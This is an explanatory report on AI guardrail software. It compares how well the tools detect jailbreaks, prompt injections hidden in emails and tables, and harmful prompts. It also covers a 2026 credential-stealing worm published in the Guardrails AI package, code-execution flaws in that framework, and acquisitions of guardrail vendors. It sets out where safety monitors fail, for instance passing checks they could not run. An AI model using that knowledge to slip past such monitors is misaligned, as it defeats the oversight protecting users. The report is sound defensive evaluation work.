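Lakera Guard's 81.9% depends partly on what counts as an error. The harmless prompts in the jailbreak sets are innocent requests phrased like attacks, and Waibl and colleagues count flagging one as an error. A security team might reasonably want to know about anyone who phrases a request that way. But Lakera Guard also flagged a fifth of the ordinary harmless prompts in the moderation test, which is harder to defend. It ran on its default policy.

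On content moderation, specialised detectors did as well as general models and were about five times as fast. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts, flagged none of the 300 harmless ones, and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. Llama Guard 4 was also fast, but it did much worse than the best open alternatives in these tests.

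General models did better than dedicated detectors on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four sets, and their median false-positive rate was 14.2%, against 50.4% for the detectors. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless prompts, but it took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about a dollar per 1,000 prompts. Dedicated detectors did better on prompt injection. PIGuard, an open model, caught 92.1% of injections with a 0.3% false-positive rate, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether a prompt was harmful, and many injections aren't harmful in themselves, so a better question might narrow the gap.

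The test was independent but not free of bias. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, suspiciously far ahead of the other systems, and a Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. When Waibl and colleagues had another model reword those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. Results for hosted services can also go out of date quickly. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on user prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because Lakera had updated the service.

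### Where the tests agree and clash

The tests agree most closely that general-purpose models detect attacks well. In the Index, Claude 3 Haiku performs about as well as the best dedicated jailbreak detector. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised most attacks but took from one to more than eight seconds, and BELLS-O shows the same trade-off with newer models. Guardrails AI and Enkrypt AI had good reason to prefer a different result, which makes this finding more believable. The three tests that measured Azure's rate of false alarms also agree that it is low.

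The tests disagree widely on how much Azure catches. In Wavestone's test, it must have caught more than two-thirds of the malicious prompts, since even a service with no false alarms can't reach an F1 of 0.8 by catching fewer. BELLS-O found 53%, and the SAGE result implies less than 1%. The mix of harms tested probably explains part of the difference. The choice of Azure function may explain more, because Microsoft sells Prompt Shields, its attack detector, separately from the harm scores. Only Waibl and colleagues name the function they called.

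Guardrails AI's results vary just as widely. It scored 0.81 on jailbreaks in its own Index but flagged every prompt in Wavestone's test. Neither result can be used to correct the other, because each test used different prompts and possibly a different validator. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a tool for running many guardrail models through one interface, says in its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* that two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test conditions, including the same revision of the dataset. By that standard, scores can't be compared across these four tests.

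### Agents that call tools

All four tests measure whether a guardrail can judge a piece of text. To protect an agent, a guardrail would also have to judge material from outside sources and the agent's tool calls. BELLS-O explicitly excludes agents, as well as attacks spread over several messages.

The first test in Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* used prompt injections hidden in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables, along with about 11,250 harmless prompts. PIGuard did best overall, with an F1 of 0.86 on emails and 0.91 on tables. The newest of three models from Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard, scored 0.63 and 0.07. It caught 58% of the attacks in emails but only 4% in tables. Another model, Sentinel, scored 0.87 on emails but 0.03 on tables.

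With this mix of data, flagging everything would give an F1 score of 0.67 on emails and 0.80 on tables, so several models that scored near 0.8 were hardly better than that. The harmless items were ordinary chat prompts rather than emails or tables, so a model could have done well partly by recognising the format. For the same reason, the test doesn't measure how often PIGuard would flag a harmless email.

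In the second test, Mozilla.ai asked two judge models, GLIDER and FlowJudge, whether an agent's tool calls were relevant and complete in 13,054 examples. GLIDER scored 0.38 and FlowJudge 0.09. Giving FlowJudge three worked examples raised its score to 0.5, but it often contradicted itself when it judged the same calls again. Its agreement between runs was about 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case it found that a call met every requirement, then marked the call down for lacking details that it included. Neither model was trained for this task, as Mozilla.ai points out. Newer models may do better, but on these results a bank could not rely on either one to catch a wrong refund by its chatbot.

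## Ownership, maintenance and security from 2024 to 2026

A guardrail that does well in tests still needs someone to fix its flaws and update it as attacks change. Since 2025, larger companies have bought Guardrails AI, Protect AI and Lakera, and Protect AI's LLM Guard has apparently lost its maintainers. Guardrails AI had a serious security incident four months before its sale.

### How the companies make money

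Guardrails AI gave away its framework and charged for a managed version. The code's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even in a commercial product. In October 2025, Guardrails AI's *Guardrails Pro* advertised the managed version as running either on hosted servers or in the customer's own cloud account. Buyers got a monitoring dashboard, graphics processors for the detection models and a private registry for their own validators. The company did not advertise a price.

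NVIDIA distributes NeMo Guardrails under the same licence, which it can afford to do because it earns most of its money from the chips that run AI models. Meta does not charge for Llama Guard, but users need their own hardware to run it. Lakera sells access to its detector and offers a free tier. Amazon and Microsoft charge by use.

Free software still costs money to run, though often not much. Suppose the bank's chatbot handles a million exchanges a month, each with one question and one answer. At the costs that Waibl and colleagues measured in BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 would take $50 to check the questions and $100 to check the answers. Screening the questions for jailbreaks would cost about $10 with LLM Guard and about $1,000 with GPT-5.2. Longer texts would cost more. BELLS-O has no cost figure for Bedrock or Azure, whose bills also rise with traffic. A bank would probably spend more than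 any of these amounts on wages for the engineers who maintain the system, so a free licence is a weak reason to choose a product that nobody else maintains.

### The malicious release of May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, to PyPI (CVE-2026-45758). Security researchers identified it within about two hours, according to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) added the package to a list of victims at about 8:05 p.m. Pacific, which is consistent with that timing.

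The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) links the campaign to a group known as TeamPCP and also names UiPath and OpenSearch among its many victims. The malware was a self-spreading worm. Google's open-source security team describes it in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages. The worm stole credentials from the machine that installed it, used them to infect every package it could reach, and tried to remain on the machine. Developers' computers are good targets for such a worm because they often hold the keys for publishing other software.

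NVD gives no number of victims. DepScope, a service that tracks software packages, recorded 54,486 weekly downloads of Guardrails AI in early May, or about 650 every two hours on average. Many users would have specified an older version, so a rough estimate is that at most a few hundred machines installed the malware before researchers spotted it. Even one could be a serious problem if it was a company's build server with access to its cloud accounts.

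Guardrails AI reported that its infrastructure had received no requests from the malicious version, and that it had found no evidence in its logs of user data leaving through its systems. However, the malware took credentials from users' machines, and OSV lists several outside domains as signs of infection. The stolen credentials would not have needed to pass through Guardrails AI's servers, so the theft could have succeeded without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

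PyPI responded by quarantining the whole project, which blocked the clean versions too. StableBuild's *guardrails-ai 0.8.2* records that an older, harmless version became impossible to install around 12 May. A bank that had pinned a clean version would have avoided the malware, but its next fresh installation could still have failed. In an advisory reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41973 · Pypi · Guardrails Ai* (2026), the company told users to get version 0.10.0 directly from GitHub.

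The advisory told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach, and search their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they hadn't created. Guardrails AI also planned to cancel all API keys for the Hub and for Snowglobe, its testing product, at 2 p.m. Pacific on 13 May. Version 0.10.2, which is safe, came out on 4 June according to DEV.co, a directory of software projects, so for more than three weeks the safe choice was to go back a version.

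It is less clear how the attacker gained the right to publish. The title of one entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* attributes the attack to the takeover of a PyPI account. But the entry's text describes a compromised account on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, and a wave of attacks on charting software on 19 May. The text probably describes a different attack, so the entry is poor evidence of what happened to Guardrails AI.

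### Flaws in the framework's own code

On 12 May, the day after the attack, a vulnerability in Guardrails Hub became public as CVE-2026-31233. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) shows that the number was reserved on 9 March, two months before the malicious release.

The flaw was in the command that installed validators. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), the command first fetched a manifest, a file describing the package, from the Hub. The manifest's `post_install` field named a script to run after installation. The framework built the script's path from the manifest and ran the script without proper checks. Anyone who could publish a malicious package to the Hub could therefore run code on the computers of people who installed it.

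OSV lists the severity as 9.8 out of 10, which seems too high. That score is for a flaw that an attacker can exploit without special privileges or any action by the victim. But by OSV's own description, the attacker must be able to publish to the Hub and the victim must install the package. The flaw also affected only versions up to 0.6.7. The framework had reached 0.10.0 by April, so by then only teams still running an old version were exposed.

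Researchers had found a similar weakness two years earlier. Early users of the framework could describe their checks in a RAIL file, written in the markup language XML. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) traces the problem to the function that read each validator's name and arguments from the file. The framework passed text from the file to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, so an attacker could replace an argument with code. HiddenLayer rated this flaw 7.8 because the victim had to load the attacker's file. HiddenLayer lists 0.5.0 as the last affected version, but GitLab lists 0.5.10, so the later version is the safer assumption.

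Both flaws resemble prompt injection because the software carried out text from outside as an instruction. A guardrail package deserves the same security review as any other software in the application, and perhaps a stricter one, because it often handles every message.

### The end of the Hub and hosted inference

That summer, Guardrails AI retired its private registry and moved its validators to PyPI, where anyone can install them without an account or an API key, according to the company's *Migrating to 0.11.0*. On 21 July, PyPI listed 76 projects from the company, 65 of which were validators. The validators include a jailbreak detector, a check that text is exactly two words long, and a check for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric.

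The migration was easy for validators that apply a simple rule. Developers had to change the installation command and the import line, but the validators kept their registered names, so most of the code around them could stay the same. The migration took more work for developers who had relied on the company's servers to run detection models, because after the shutdown they had to run the models on their own machines or set up a server for them. The company had introduced its hosted inference in July 2024 as a free preview, with checks for personal data, profanity and toxicity that took less than a second (Guardrails AI, 2024).

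According to Guardrails AI's documentation, some detection models take tens of seconds on an ordinary processor but only milliseconds on a graphics processor. A bank that had used the free service might therefore have to rent graphics processors to keep its chatbot responsive, which could be expensive. But it would no longer need to send customers' messages to another company for checking.

The migration guide gives the closing date as 6 August, but AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a conference organiser's directory entry last checked on 28 August, gives 25 August. The company may have allowed a short extension, but 6 August is the better date to use because it comes from the company itself. On 5 October, Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* still gave that date, but it also still described the shutdown as a future event, which suggests that nobody had updated it since the summer.

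Guardrails AI doesn't explain in the guide why it closed the services, and the order of events is not evidence that the attack or the Hub flaw was the reason. The closure retired the command that had contained the flaw, but it also made users depend more on PyPI, the registry where the malicious version had appeared. That is a reasonable tradeoff because many people watch PyPI for malware and its staff can quarantine a project quickly, though installing a fixed version is still a sensible precaution.

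### The sale to Harvey

On 9 September 2026, Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI, its fourth acquisition of the year. Rajpal, Simjee and their team were to join Harvey's product and engineering organisation. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, confirmed the deal the next day. The firm is also a Harvey customer, according to *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation and acquires Guardrails* (Stanciuc, 2026).

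Harvey could easily afford the purchase, though it did not announce the price. Stanciuc reports that Harvey had just raised $550 million and that its annual recurring revenue had passed $400 million, from more than 3,000 customers. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Raises $550m at $15.5bn Val, Buys Guardrails AI* values Harvey at $15.5 billion, slightly less than Stanciuc does. Guardrails AI's investors included Microsoft, which sells a competing product and whose lawyers use Harvey.

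Harvey said it wanted the team's help making its agents more reliable. These agents carry out legal work over hours or days, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows before a lawyer sees any of it. Checking each piece of text would catch only some of these mistakes, because an agent can write polite, harmless prose at every step and still rely on the wrong version of a contract.

Snowglobe, a second Guardrails AI product introduced in 2025, suits this problem better. It tests an agent before launch by having synthetic users talk to it. The developer describes the agent's purpose, and Snowglobe creates users with different personalities and goals who hold conversations of several turns. Many behave like ordinary customers rather than attackers. A simulated customer of the bank might dispute an overdraft fee, lose patience after the third answer and demand a refund. If the chatbot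 promises money it has no authority to pay, the developers can fix the fault and keep the conversation as a test for later versions.

According to AI Engineer, MasterClass, an online education company, used Snowglobe to produce synthetic data, and Changi Airport Group used it to test for hallucinations and toxic language. In 2025 Guardrails AI said customers were generating tens of thousands of simulated conversations before deploying their agents. The company didn't say how many customers it had or how many faults the simulations revealed.

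Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the company was "putting their know-how underneath every agent we ship", and the team was to start work on Harvey's own products immediately. The announcement contains no promise to maintain the open-source framework and no information on whether outside customers can keep using Guardrails Pro and Snowglobe. The licence lets existing users keep and modify the code, but Harvey has no duty to fix it for them. A company that builds on the framework now should be prepared to maintain its own copy.

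### What the other owners did

The history of LLM Guard is a discouraging precedent. Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company, bought LLM Guard's owner, Protect AI, in 2025. Ben reports in *LLM Guard Is Archived* that the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, after more than a year of slowing development. He writes for Grepture, which sells a replacement, so he has a commercial interest in advising readers to move the checks into a paid gateway. But any reader could confirm the archiving on GitHub, and he would gain little by inventing it.

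LLM Guard still installs and runs, but its more than 35 scanners will gradually become less useful because nobody is updating the detection models or adding patterns for new kinds of password and access key. It also depends on particular versions of other Python packages. As those age, a team will have to either keep old software throughout its application or repair LLM Guard itself. The licence permits a private copy but, as Ben points out, an unmaintained copy has the same problem as the original.

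Unlike Palo Alto, Harvey doesn't sell guardrails to other software companies, so it has little commercial reason to support outside users of the framework. But if Harvey's engineers run the code in their own products, they will want to fix it anyway, and publishing the fixes would take little extra work. One precedent isn't enough to show whether Harvey's different position is more likely to help or hurt outside users.

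| Product | Owner | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | Harvey, since September 2026 | Version 0.11 came out before the sale; Harvey has not committed to further work |
| NeMo Guardrails | NVIDIA | Version 0.25.0 came out on 19 November 2026 |
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, was still the current version in August 2026 |
| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks, since 2025 | Read-only since July 2026, according to Ben |
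| Lakera Guard | Check Point, since 2025 | Still on sale as a hosted service |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Still on sale as a metered service |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Microsoft | Still on sale, now under the name Foundry Safety |

Lakera's buyer, Check Point, is also a cybersecurity company. Lakera Guard was probably updated during the BELLS-O tests, which suggests that someone is still working on it. Customers of a hosted service get such updates automatically but can't refuse one that raises more false alarms.

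Meta's support for Llama Guard is harder to judge. Downloaded weights keep working even if Meta stops supporting them, and a classifier has less code to maintain than a framework. But Meta went at least 15 months without replacing Llama Guard 4, a long time in this field, and by then other open models had overtaken the model in BELLS-O.

NeMo Guardrails has the clearest record of active maintenance. The *nemoguardrails* page on pepy.tech, which tracks Python packages, dates version 0.25.0 to 19 November 2026. Earlier releases fixed safety faults. NVIDIA acknowledges that before version 0.24.0, the software could count a check as passed when it could not interpret the content-safety model's reply. Its server could also return a pass when it had not been able to run the requested check. A team using an abandoned package with faults like these would have to find them itself.

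Frequent releases also create work. Version 0.24.0 removed the `output_mapping` setting, and any custom check that still uses it now produces an error. A bank would need to test each new version before adopting it, and a small team may fall behind.

### What downloads and stars can show

Harvey said that developers download the Guardrails AI framework more than 250,000 times a month, about 25 times the figure at the Hub's launch in February 2024. But growth seems to have stalled in 2026. AI Engineer reports that the company counted 259,162 downloads in the month before March, and DepScope's weekly figure for early May is equivalent to about 236,000 a month. Harvey may have rounded down the 259,162 figure.

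NeMo Guardrails had nearly twice as many downloads, with 479,164 in the 30 days before late November, according to pepy.tech. That doesn't show that it has twice as many users, because companies often test software by installing everything from scratch after each change to the code, and every installation can count as a download. One team that does this 50 times a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to guardrails-ai* warns that its counts may include such automated builds, as well as copying by mirror sites.

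The mix of NeMo versions suggests that automation accounts for many of the downloads. Version 0.21.0, released in March, still made up 15.5% of downloads in the latest quarter, although NVIDIA had released several newer versions. People installing a package for the first time usually get the newest version, whereas an automated build keeps fetching the version its developers specified. Those builds may serve live applications or abandoned experiments that are still running.

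Rankings built from package data can be even less informative. PyPI Stats lists Google's text-to-speech library, which has 55 million downloads a month, as the first alternative to Guardrails AI. The site ranks packages by shared labels and a health score, neither of which shows whether two packages do the same job.

DEV.co counted 7,100 GitHub stars and 640 forks for Guardrails AI in July 2026. Developers star projects that interest them, much like bookmarking a page, and few remove the star when they stop using the software. A fork is a copy of the code. Making one takes slightly more commitment, but many developers do it only to suggest a small change.

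PyPI's counts also miss most users of competing products, because Llama Guard's users download model weights and customers of Lakera, Amazon and Microsoft send text to a hosted service. Numbers of paying customers and of messages checked would be far better evidence, but Guardrails AI published neither before the sale, and Harvey gave only the download figures in its announcement.
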